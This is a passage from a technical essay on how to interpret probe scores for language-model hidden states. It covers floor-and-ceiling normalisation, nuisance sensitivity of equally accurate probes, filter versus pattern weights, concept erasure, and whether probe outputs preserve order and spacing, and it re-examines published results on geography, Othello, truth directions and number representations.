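A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the best predictor from O, and a U of 1 means it does as well as any predictor could from the input. U can be negative, because a probe may do worse than the best predictor from O.

Garg tested the method on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to do meta-analysis. Each input consists of several studies' estimates of one effect and their sampling variances σᵢ². The true effects differ between studies with a variance τ², which the network never sees. If τ² were known, the ideal weight for each study would be 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O contains only the sampling variances, so beating the floor requires information about τ², which the network must infer from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg generated the data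 and could therefore calculate the floor and ceiling exactly.

Garg then moved the trained network to noisier studies. The figures for the largest network are averages over five training runs.

| Data | R² of probe | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

The first U is (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 0.78, and the second is (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09), which is 0.82. The drop in R² from 0.64 to 0.40 looks like damage to the representation. But on the new data, even a perfect reader of the input could reach only 0.47, and the network still recovered about the same share of what was available. (The rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is too small to mean anything, since U varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08.)

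Headroom can shrink because the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input stops revealing that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08, so headroom shrank mainly because noisy estimates reveal less about τ². Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because with linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the hidden state to O fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also halved.

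I trust the comparison of U before and after the shift more than the value of U. When Garg estimated the reference points with linear decoders instead of calculating them exactly, the ceiling on the original data was only 0.63, and U was 0.95 before the shift and 0.96 after it. U stays flat with either method, but "78% of the headroom" and "95% of the headroom" would describe the same network very differently. A steady U also does not mean that the network performed equally well. Its prediction error rose twelvefold, and the ratio of that error to the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ² rose from 1.03 to 2.08. The ratio may have risen partly because the estimator has an unfair advantage and partly because the network made worse use of what it represented.

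### Four published claims, measured again

Garg also computed floors for four well-known studies of language models. For these, O was a surface description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences in a place name. Garg trained a decoder to predict the target from this description, using the original probe's training examples. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which is exact for the board game Othello and a guess elsewhere. For categorical targets, accuracy replaces R².

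| Target | Floor | Probe score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide, Llama-2 7B / 70B | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US, 7B / 70B | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City, 7B / 70B | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello square black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| The same, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello square mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
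| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

*Geography.* Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Spelling alone explains a surprising amount of this result, presumably because place names differ by region and some strings include a state's name. The probes still recover 63% to 77% of the headroom for the world and the US, so the claim holds up well. The suggestion that larger models may form a map of New York City does not hold up, because the 70B model's score lies within the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Borough names and numbers in the strings could produce that score.

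In Othello, the floor is the accuracy achievable by knowing who placed each disc, without working out which discs later moves flipped. A linear probe for black and white scores below this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The nonlinear probe recovers 45% of the headroom above the floor. For "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe recovers 92%, which strongly supports the claim that the network represents the real board. Lee and colleagues had used the same contrast to argue that the choice of feature matters, and the floor now lets us measure how large the contrast is.

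Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true from false statements. Within the datasets of number comparisons, wording alone predicts truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so testing a probe on the same kind of data it was trained on reveals very little about the network. Transfer to Spanish–English translations is much better evidence, because wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help there. The probes also did well on negated translations, with accuracies of 96% and 99% against a floor of 50%. They did not always transfer, however. When probes were trained on statements about cities and tested on the negations of those statements, the one on the 13B model was right 75% of the time and the one on the 70B model 37%, which is below chance.

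Chen and others trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model. A simple classifier on the words of the conversations does about as well on all four. Language models wrote these conversations to reveal the attributes, so the probes' accuracies cannot establish that the chat model represents its user, though it may. U is also nearly useless here because the word classifier leaves so little room for improvement. For education, the probe scored 0.96 and the word classifier 0.97, and this one-point difference gives a U of −0.24.

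These values are hard to call floors by Garg's own definition. The letters of a place name are essentially the whole input, so the floor and the ceiling should be almost equal. Garg acknowledges that the description holds, in principle, the same information as the input. The estimated floor is a measure of usable information, because it depends on how much a decoder can *learn* from the letters with the probe's training data. The headroom is then what the language model adds through its earlier training or its computation. This is sensible to measure, but U is only approximate for these studies, because a stronger decoder or more training examples could raise the floor and lower U, while the assumed ceiling of 1 may make U too low. The comparisons with the floor in New York and in Othello don't depend on the assumed ceiling.

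### Which probes give answers that do not depend on coordinates?

All of these measures still depend on which probes we allow. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the choice from a principle. At its last layer, a language model computes a score for each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state h by a matrix Λ. Suppose we replace h by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and Λ by ΛA⁻¹. Then

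(ΛA⁻¹)(Ah) = Λh

and every output stays the same. The entries of the hidden state are thus partly arbitrary, much as the zero of a temperature scale is. Lee and Kondor prove a converse. If two networks give identical scores on all inputs, then under mild conditions their last hidden states differ only by such a matrix, plus a constant shift if the readout includes one. They conclude that a family of probes should be *coordinate-stable*, which means that whatever score a probe in the family can compute from h, some probe in the same family can compute from Ah + c.

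Replacing the activation vector h with Ah + c, where A is invertible, doesn't change what a linear probe can read, because any linear function of h is also a linear function of Ah + c. It can change what a probe can read from a single entry. Suppose the attribute is h₁ and we switch to new coordinates k₁ = h₁ + h₂ and k₂ = h₁ − h₂. Then h₁ is (k₁ + k₂)/2, and no single entry contains it any more. The claim that "one neuron encodes the attribute" can therefore be true of one network and false of another that behaves identically.

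Lee and Kondor also prove that the only simple coordinate-stable families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, where "simple" means that the probes form a finite-dimensional vector space of continuous functions. Linear probes have degree 1. Quadratic probes, which have degree 2, add products of pairs of entries, and probes need these products to detect some attributes. When the label was whether two hidden bits were equal, linear probes performed at chance (0.501) and quadratic probes were perfect. On the language model Pythia-410m, a linear combination of probe scores for a subject and a verb detected number agreement with an AUROC of 0.755, and a degree-2 combination reached 0.955.

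Othello has the same structure. Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" (belongs to the player about to move) and whose turn it is, so a network can represent both of these linearly while a linear probe for "black" fails. A linear probe's failure is evidence only that the network doesn't encode the attribute linearly, and the network may still encode it in another form.

The theorem is more limited than it may seem. A multilayer perceptron of fixed width is also coordinate-stable, because its first layer can absorb any change of coordinates. The theorem excludes such perceptrons only because they do not form a finite-dimensional vector space, which is a requirement about simplicity. Stability also guarantees only that an equivalent probe exists, and training may not find it. Many researchers penalise large weights, and a change of coordinates changes which weights are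 large, so even a linear probe's accuracy can change. The exact symmetry holds only at the last layer, but most probing is done on middle layers, where Lee and Kondor expect weaker or different symmetries.

### Can we compare differences in accuracy?

If one probe's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and another's from 0.90 to 0.95, both get five more labels right in every hundred. But the two gains are not equal as measures of encoding, because their relative size depends on the unit. The first improvement removes a sixth of the remaining errors and the second removes half. If the two labels are equally common and each probe always gives its prediction a probability equal to its accuracy, the first improvement adds 0.07 bits of usable information and the second adds 0.18.

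Adjusting for a baseline does not settle whether two gains in accuracy are equal. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses *probe error reduction*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error on the real task to the error on a control task with shuffled labels. This equals Garg's U with the control accuracy as the floor and a ceiling of 1. If the control error is 0.5 in both cases, both scores rise by 0.10, and the gains look equal again. If the second task is easier and its control error is 0.2, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.75. So a claim that the gains are equal must specify the unit and the baseline, and nothing known about encoding favors one choice. By the standards of measurement theory, accuracy is at best an ordinal measure of encoding. R² does somewhat better if we define encoding as usable information. For a probe whose predictions are normal distributions with a fixed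 variance of one half, usable information is exactly Var(T) × R², so equal differences in R² on a single dataset are equal differences in usable information.

Rankings are more robust than differences, but only when networks are compared on the same dataset. All networks then share the same floor and ceiling, so U ranks them in the same order as R² does. Across datasets, the order can change. In Llama-2-7B, the probe for places worldwide has a higher R² than the probe for the release dates of songs, films and books (0.88 against 0.79). But spelling predicts the places far better than the dates, so the dates score slightly higher on U (0.75 against 0.70).

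Even on one dataset, the ranking of two networks or layers may depend on how they are compared. Hewitt and Liang found that the first layer of ELMo has higher part-of-speech accuracy than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4, apparently because words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Neither layer is therefore better at encoding part of speech on both measures. Zhang and Bowman's best trained network, by contrast, outperformed the untrained one both with all the probe's training data and with 1% of it. That ranking is safe to report, but the 3-point gap doesn't measure how much the network learned.

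## Does a probe score track the intended attribute or one correlated with it?

Two probes can be equally accurate on the same hidden states and still measure different things. Klein shows this with a very small example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. If service is the target, food is a nuisance attribute. Compare the scores

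s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the four possible reviews get these scores:

| Service | Food | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.6 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1.0 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.6 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if an editor rewrites only the sentence about the food, s₁ stays the same and s₂ changes by 0.6. More test reviews would not distinguish the two scores, because both would still have an AUROC of 1.

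The AUROC is even less sensitive to the influence of food when food and service are correlated in the test data. Suppose the food is also good in 90% of the reviews with good service and also bad in 90% of those with bad service. If α is 1.5, s₂ gives more weight to the food than to the service, so it ranks a good meal with rude waiters above a bad meal with kind ones. But only 0.1 × 0.1 of the pairs come out in the wrong order, so the AUROC is still 0.99. A score equal to N, which ignores the service, gets 0.90.

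### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychological tests have the same problem. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) called for two kinds of evidence. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same attribute. *Discriminant* evidence is that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other attributes. Their classic example of a failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its sense-of-humour part correlated at 0.30 and 0.31 with two other parts of the same test, but at 0.48 and 0.40 with the comprehension and vocabulary parts of a test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that it measured anything distinctively social.

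Convergent evidence has to come from different methods, because two tests that share a method can agree for that reason alone. Two probes trained on the same labelled reviews have almost everything in common, so their agreement is better evidence of reliability than of validity. Agreement with human labels can mislead in the same way. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, recounts a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both apparently took negative words as a sign of rejection. A probe trained on such ratings would learn the same mistake, which would raise its accuracy as measured against those ratings.

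Restaurants with better service tend to have better food, so even a perfect measure of service would correlate with food. Klein therefore requires only that the score not depend on the nuisance (food) *once the target (service) is fixed*. The text edits described earlier can provide convergent evidence, if the score changes when only the service changes, and discriminant evidence, if it stays the same when only the food changes. A careful edit keeps the rest of the text the same, whereas two separate reviews with different food labels usually differ in many other ways too.

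### Sixty-five equally accurate probes

Klein ran this test on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of target and nuisance. Klein took hidden states from seven depths in each model and averaged them over the tokens of each text. The probes fitted at each depth were a difference of means, logistic regressions with five strengths of penalty on large weights, and four versions of partial least squares, which combines a few directions that vary closely with the label. This gave 70 standard probes per model and setting, and Klein fitted another 35 after erasing the nuisance from the hidden states. Klein resampled the training texts so that target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them.

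Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. For Amazon reviews, it added or removed either negations (for instance, changing "doesn't work" to "fails") or references to the writer, such as "I". Two language models then judged each pair without knowing which text had been edited. Klein kept an edit only if both models found that the target was unchanged, the text was still fluent and there was no other major change of meaning, and if the nuisance had really changed. This left 41% of the restaurant edits, 93% of the biographies, 58% of the negation edits and 68% of the first-person edits. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much rewording alone moves the scores.

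The *nuisance shift* in the table is the average change in score when only the nuisance changes, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A shift of 1 means the nuisance moves the score as far as the target does. Each cell gives the number of standard probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01, followed by the range of their nuisance shifts. Target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts.

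| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment | food sentiment | 9 probes, 0.54 to 0.83 | 8 probes, 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | gender | 65 probes, 0.09 to 0.42 | 61 probes, 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | negation | 45 probes, 0.03 to 0.12 | 60 probes, 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative sentiment | first person | 27 probes, 0.11 to 0.22 | 49 probes, 0.06 to 0.25 |

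For Qwen on the biographies, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to it. Changing the gender of the person described barely moves the occupation score of some of these probes, but moves the score of others two-fifths of the way from one occupation to the other. Placebo edits had a median effect of 0.01 to 0.06, so ordinary sensitivity to wording cannot explain the larger shifts.

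A slightly higher AUROC is also not a reliable reason to prefer one probe over another. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 in one setting to +0.38 in another. Convergent evidence did not help choose between probes either. On the restaurant reviews, all the near-best probes responded strongly to edits of the service, shifting by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, but their shifts in response to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

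An additional setting used comments labelled for toxicity. When toxic training comments usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and harmless ones usually did not, the most accurate probes tended to give harmless comments about these groups higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that mentioned neither group. The judges rejected most of the edits in this setting, but these scores are for unedited comments.

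The edits are the weakest part of the study. The two judges agreed poorly to moderately on which edits to accept, and two other language models flagged 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as changing the opinion or a fact, or garbling the text. The restaurant edits have human labels, and according to these, 94% of the accepted edits were correct. When the training correlation was 90%, the ranking of probes by nuisance shift also hardly depended on which edits Klein kept. There is less evidence on how widely the results apply, because the study covers linear probes on two fairly small models and tests one named nuisance at a time, so a probe that passes the test for gender may still respond to the length of the biography.

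### Where the sensitivity comes from

How strongly a probe picks up a nuisance seems to depend more on its training sample than on how often the nuisance goes with the target in ordinary language. In the Amazon reviews, negations appear in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet when each nuisance agreed with sentiment in 90% of the training sample, the median shift was larger for first-person words (0.12 to 0.17) than for negations (0.05 to 0.06). Training on samples with 50% agreement, where the nuisance doesn't predict the target, brought the near-best probes' average shifts to within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both Amazon settings.

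On the restaurant reviews some sensitivity remained, up to 0.28 with Qwen. A little algebra shows why. Suppose that turning the service from bad to good adds a vector u to the hidden state, and turning the food from bad to good adds v, both of length 1. Let ρ be the share of training reviews in which food and service agree. A share ρ of the reviews with good service then have good food, compared with 1 − ρ of those with bad service, so the difference of means is

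d = u + (2ρ − 1)v

An edit to the food moves the score by d·v, and the gap between the service classes, with the food balanced, is d·u. The nuisance shift is therefore

d·v / d·u = (u·v + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1) u·v)

If u and v are perpendicular and ρ is 0.9, the shift is 0.8. In Klein's simulation of this case, it was about 0.75 for every standard probe. If ρ is 0.5, the shift is u·v, the cosine between the two directions, so balanced data remove it only when the directions are perpendicular. The cosine between service and food in the real networks was 0.65 to 0.83. Klein could predict the food shift of difference-of-means probes from this geometry with an average error of 0.11. Logistic probes chosen for their accuracy had much smaller shifts on the same balanced data, 0.13 on Qwen and 0.00 on Gemma. These probes can point away from u if that helps to cancel the effect of food.

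### Why a probe's weights are not the network's encoding

This freedom has a price, which brain researchers noticed first. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider two measurement channels:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best readout is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. Its weights, (1, −1), make the two channels look equally important, although x₂ carries no signal. A surgeon who used these weights to find the tissue responsible for a function could cut in the wrong place.

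Haufe and colleagues call such weights a *filter*, and distinguish them from the *activation pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single readout ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Suppose the signal has variance 1 and the noise, which is independent of it, has variance 4. The rows of Σ are then (5, 4) and (4, 4), and Σw is (5 − 4, 4 − 4), or (1, 0). The pattern correctly puts the signal in the first channel alone.

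The same applies to hidden states, with their entries in place of the channels. A logistic probe's weights are a filter, and the difference of means for a yes-or-no label is a pattern. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested concept activation vectors in two-dimensional simulations and found that a classifier's weights deviated from the direction assigned to the concept, while the pattern recovered it. Anyone who compares concept directions, or claims that a network stores a concept along one of them, needs to know which kind of vector they have.

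However, the pattern can give a worse score than the filter. In the two-channel example, the pattern gives x₁, which still contains all the noise, whereas the filter cancels the noise through its weight of −1 on x₂. A large weight on an entry that carries a nuisance may therefore mean either that the probe relies on the nuisance or that it cancels it. One has to change the nuisance and see whether the score changes to tell which is true.

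Patterns can also include correlated attributes, as the formula for d shows whenever ρ is not 0.5. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses patterns because classifier weights tend to pick up distractors, but it still has to separate the directions of correlated concepts afterwards. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) instead uses an *encoding probe*, which reconstructs the hidden state from several attributes at once and measures what each one adds with the others held fixed. In text and speech models, words and syntax both contributed independently, and words accounted for more of the variance. In the service and food example, this regression would recover u and v separately even at ρ = 0.9, provided that the effects are additive.

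### Can one erase the nuisance?

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use other features even when the probed concept's own features predict the labels perfectly. In an invented example, let z be the feature that belongs to the probed concept and m one that belongs to another task. The positive examples are at (z, m) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of z alone classifies all four correctly, and the nearest points are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that uses z + m also classifies them correctly, but every point is √2 (about 1.41) from its boundary. A classifier that maximises the distance to the nearest points will therefore use z + m. Under mild conditions, so will logistic regression on separable data if it runs long enough without a penalty.

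This matters for *concept erasure*, which tries to delete an attribute from the hidden states. One method trains a probe for the attribute, removes the component of every hidden state along the probe's weights, and repeats. In the example, it removes the component along (1, 1), so (z, m) becomes ((z − m)/2, (m − z)/2). A classifier for the other task that used only m now receives (m − z)/2 instead, so its output depends on z, the concept the method was supposed to remove.

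Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing in trained networks. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a good method should have left them unchanged. One task was to spot contradictions between paired sentences, with negation as the unwanted concept. Erasure reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation above zero between negation and contradiction. When erasure was stopped early in a synthetic task with sentence length as the unwanted concept, a classifier that had ignored length came to depend on it, and changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Training the network against a probe also failed to remove the concept fully.

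Klein's nuisance-erased probe avoids part of this problem by estimating the direction to remove within each target class. Among reviews that all praise the service, the difference between those with good and bad food is v, however strongly food and service are correlated in the sample. The probe had a gender shift of 0.07 on the biographies with Qwen, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary logistic probe of equivalent AUROC. On the restaurant reviews, the food shift fell from 0.83 to 0.34, which is still substantial. Erasure also removes whatever the target shares with the nuisance. If u and v have a cosine of 0.8, projecting out v leaves 0.6 of the length of u. The method also needs labels for the nuisance, so it can't remove one that nobody has identified.

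The same labels can be used to choose among existing probes. Klein picked the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as female surgeons and male nurses. Choosing among the standard probes this way lowered the gender shift on Qwen from 0.22 to 0.13 and the food shift from 0.69 to 0.54, while overall AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. When the erased probes were also candidates, the shifts fell to 0.03 and 0.34. However, a probe can have a high AUROC on these texts and still respond to the nuisance. The score −N would rank them perfectly, and so would s₂ with α = 0.6, which still moves when only the food changes.

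### When is a correlated cue good enough?

Many people who train probes only want good predictions. Haufe and colleagues accept this aim for brain-computer interfaces, where decoding what a paralysed patient intends matters more than interpreting the weights. A website that wants to flag complaints about service may also do well with a probe that depends partly on food, as long as future reviews resemble current ones. If a score depends only on food (N), its AUROC for service equals the share of reviews in which food and service agree, so it falls from 0.90 at 90% agreement to 0.50 at 50% and 0.10 at 10%.

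This defence seems right for prediction within one distribution, but it does not justify naming the score "service sentiment". It also doesn't justify comparing groups by their scores, even when the distribution never changes. If being described as a man raises the surgeon score, male surgeons will on average score higher than female surgeons with otherwise identical biographies. Pita describes a case in which language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. In ten of nineteen codes, the models' errors varied with who was speaking, and for low educational ambition they were large enough to reverse the sign of a relationship. These were prompted models, not probes, but a probe score that also reflects a nuisance variable would distort a regression in the same way.

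*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint about social science that measures novelty, creativity or bias with *embeddings*, the vectors that a network assigns to whole texts. Researchers often take a convenient quantity, usually a cosine, and name it after the construct they want to measure. The paper argues theoretically that if a construct and its nuisances are independent normal variables with equal variance, one can rotate them into each other without changing the distribution of texts, so unlabelled texts cannot reveal which axis is the construct. Labels can, but only if the construct and the nuisance sometimes vary separately in the labelled data. In Jayabahu's ally prompts, described earlier, the true bit and the prescribed answer always varied together.

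Li and colleagues also coded 17 influential papers that propose such measures. Eleven gave full evidence of reliability, but none gave full discriminant evidence. Li and colleagues argue that correlation with human labels is not enough, because people and classifiers may both mistake African American English for toxicity, and that shared error would produce a high correlation.

Their worked example shows how hard it is to get the discriminant step right. They trained a score for gratitude in online comments and found that topic features, derived from word frequencies, explained 78% of its variance. They conclude that the score can largely be predicted from nuisance variables. But people express gratitude with words such as "thanks", so the topic features probably capture much of the construct itself and would predict even a perfect score. The regression also does not hold gratitude fixed,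 as Klein's test does. Their list of errors is stronger evidence of a problem, since the score counted a sarcastic "thank you" to someone ungrateful as gratitude.

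## Do probe scores preserve the order and spacing of an attribute?

A probe that responds only to toxicity could still give a death threat a lower score than an everyday insult. Its scores would then not preserve the order of toxicity, or its spacing, meaning the relative sizes of the differences between examples. Most probes learn from yes-or-no labels, which separate two classes but don't rank the examples within each class.

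### What yes-or-no labels can support

Suppose raters have labelled a threat and an insult as toxic, and a question and a greeting as harmless. The table gives the outputs of two invented probes. The last column gives 2 raised to the power of probe A's output.

| Comment | Label | Probe A | Probe B | 2 to the power of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | toxic | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Insult | toxic | 2 | 4 | 4 |
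| Question | harmless | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greeting | harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three columns have an AUROC of 1. The threat is twice as toxic as the insult according to probe A, four times as toxic according to the last column, and half as toxic according to probe B. Probe A and the last column have the same AUROC because applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change it. Probes A and B have the same AUROC because it depends only on how toxic comments rank against harmless ones, not on how toxic comments rank against each other. With ten toxic and ten harmless comments, more than 13 trillion different rankings have an AUROC of 1, since the comments within each class can be in any order. An AUROC of 1 therefore supports only the claim that every toxic comment in the data scores above every harmless one, not any claim about order within a class.

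Training on such labels has the same limit. A logistic probe learns to estimate the log-odds that a comment is toxic, which depend on how clear the case is. A severe but veiled threat can therefore score lower than a mild but unmistakable swear word. Mild comments are often also the borderline ones, so the outputs may still order comments fairly well by severity. Checking whether they do requires graded severity ratings.

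Graded ratings can come from a written rubric. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 rubrics that grade how much a test question demands of some ability, from level 0 to level 5 and above. For example, the puzzle in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. One could check whether a probe for such a demand ranks questions in the same order as the rubric levels. A language model applies the rubrics to large sets of questions, so the rater should be a different model from the one being probed. Agreement would support treating the probe's scores as ordinal. Treating them as an interval scale would also require a reason to think the levels are equally far apart.

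### Distances in a sentence's tree

Some attributes have their own scale. In grammar, a *dependency tree* links every word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "Ada gave Ben books", "Ada", "Ben" and "books" all depend on "gave", so each is one link from "gave" and two from the others.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the hidden states of language models. Their *structural probe* is a matrix B, which they trained so that

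|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

for all pairs of words in a sentence. They used the squared distance because it worked better in practice. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, showed that ordinary distance cannot work at all for most trees. In the example, "Ada" and "Ben" must be 2 apart and "gave" must be 1 from each, so "gave" has to lie exactly halfway between them. For the same reason, it has to lie halfway between "Ada" and "books". But then "Ben" and "books" are the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

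Squared distances avoid this problem. Put "gave" at (0, 0, 0), "Ada" at (1, 0, 0), "Ben" at (0, 1, 0) and "books" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from "gave" to each of the others is 1, and between any two of the others it is 1² + 1² = 2. The same construction works for any tree if every link gets its own axis. A path of m links then consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between its ends is m. Coenen and colleagues also proved that for every power below 2, some tree cannot be represented. Adding and multiplying represented the joining of rods equally well, but here the choice of numerical relation determines whether a homomorphism exists.

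Hewitt and Manning rebuilt each tree by linking its words in the way that minimized the total predicted distance. The table compares two trained models with two baselines. One baseline links each word to the next, and the other uses an untrained layer with random weights to mix each word with its context.

| Hidden states | Links correct | Rank correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
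| Untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

A similar probe for a word's depth in the tree picked the correct top word in 90.1% of sentences on BERT-large, against 64.4% with the untrained layer. These are good results for order, but they are less informative about spacing, even though the probe was trained to predict spacing. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, as does the tree that minimises total distance, so cubing every predicted distance would change neither column.

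Coenen and colleagues measured spacing under the structural probe. Every link in a tree has length 1, but the average squared distance ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. Links to the particles of phrasal verbs were relatively short, while links within fixed multi-word expressions were relatively long. They suggest that BERT represents something quantitative about syntax beyond the tree. The errors are systematic whatever their cause, so the probe's distances can't establish that one pair of words is twice as far apart in the tree as another.

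### What a regression can impose

Researchers have trained linear probes to predict latitude, longitude and dates, which all have familiar scales. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe of places worldwide has an R² of 0.91, so its typical error is about 0.3 standard deviations (the square root of the unexplained 0.09). That is precise enough to compare distances between continents, but far too coarse for distances within a city.

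These probes output degrees because they were trained on degrees, so the even spacing of their outputs may not reflect even spacing in the hidden states. For example, suppose a network represents the numbers 1, 10 and 100 as the invented values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probe with w = (9, 99) and b = 1 returns exactly 1, 10 and 100. A probe with w = (1, 2) and b = 0 returns their base-10 logarithms, 0, 1 and 2. A probe with w = (99, 9) and b = 1 returns 1, 100 and 10, which swaps the last two numbers. All three probes fit their training targets perfectly, so we can't infer from the fit how the hidden states are arranged.

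A probe with few training values and many dimensions can fit almost any targets perfectly. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) trained a probe to predict the logarithms of 26 numbers from hidden states with 4,096 entries. It fitted perfectly at every layer, so, as Cacioli recognised, the fit could not be used to choose a layer. The probe would almost certainly have fitted the numbers themselves, or a random shuffle of them, just as well.

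Testing the probe on values left out of its training data avoids this problem, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes pass such a test. Their success shows that the hidden states contain *some* direction along which places are spaced roughly as on a map. Showing that the hidden states as a whole have this spacing requires comparing distances between them before any regression has chosen a direction.

### Are numbers evenly spaced?

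The dispute about numbers depends on this distinction. As Cacioli recounts, Zhu and others concluded from linear probes that language models encode numbers linearly, so that 10 is as far from 20 as 510 is from 520. Other researchers found that the spacing shrinks as the numbers grow, as on a logarithmic scale.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of reducing hidden states to a single line. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS), which Klein also used, uses the values as its target. The study took numbers close to successive powers of ten and measured the factor by which the gaps between neighbouring powers grow. If the spacing is linear, the gaps are 90, 900, 9,000 and so on, so the factor is 10. If it is logarithmic,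 all gaps are equal and the factor is 1.

| Model | PCA: rank correlation | PCA: growth factor | PLS: rank correlation | PLS: growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

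Both methods usually preserve order well, as measured by rank correlation. But the growth factor is higher with PLS in every model, and for Mistral the spacing changes from almost exactly logarithmic to more than linear, though the standard deviation between runs is 8.28, so the exact figure is unreliable. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that PLS distorts the spacing because the target values influence which direction it finds. This is plausible, since the largest numbers dominate a target that spans several powers of ten. But the two methods also used different layers, each the one where that method fitted best, which may explain part of the difference.

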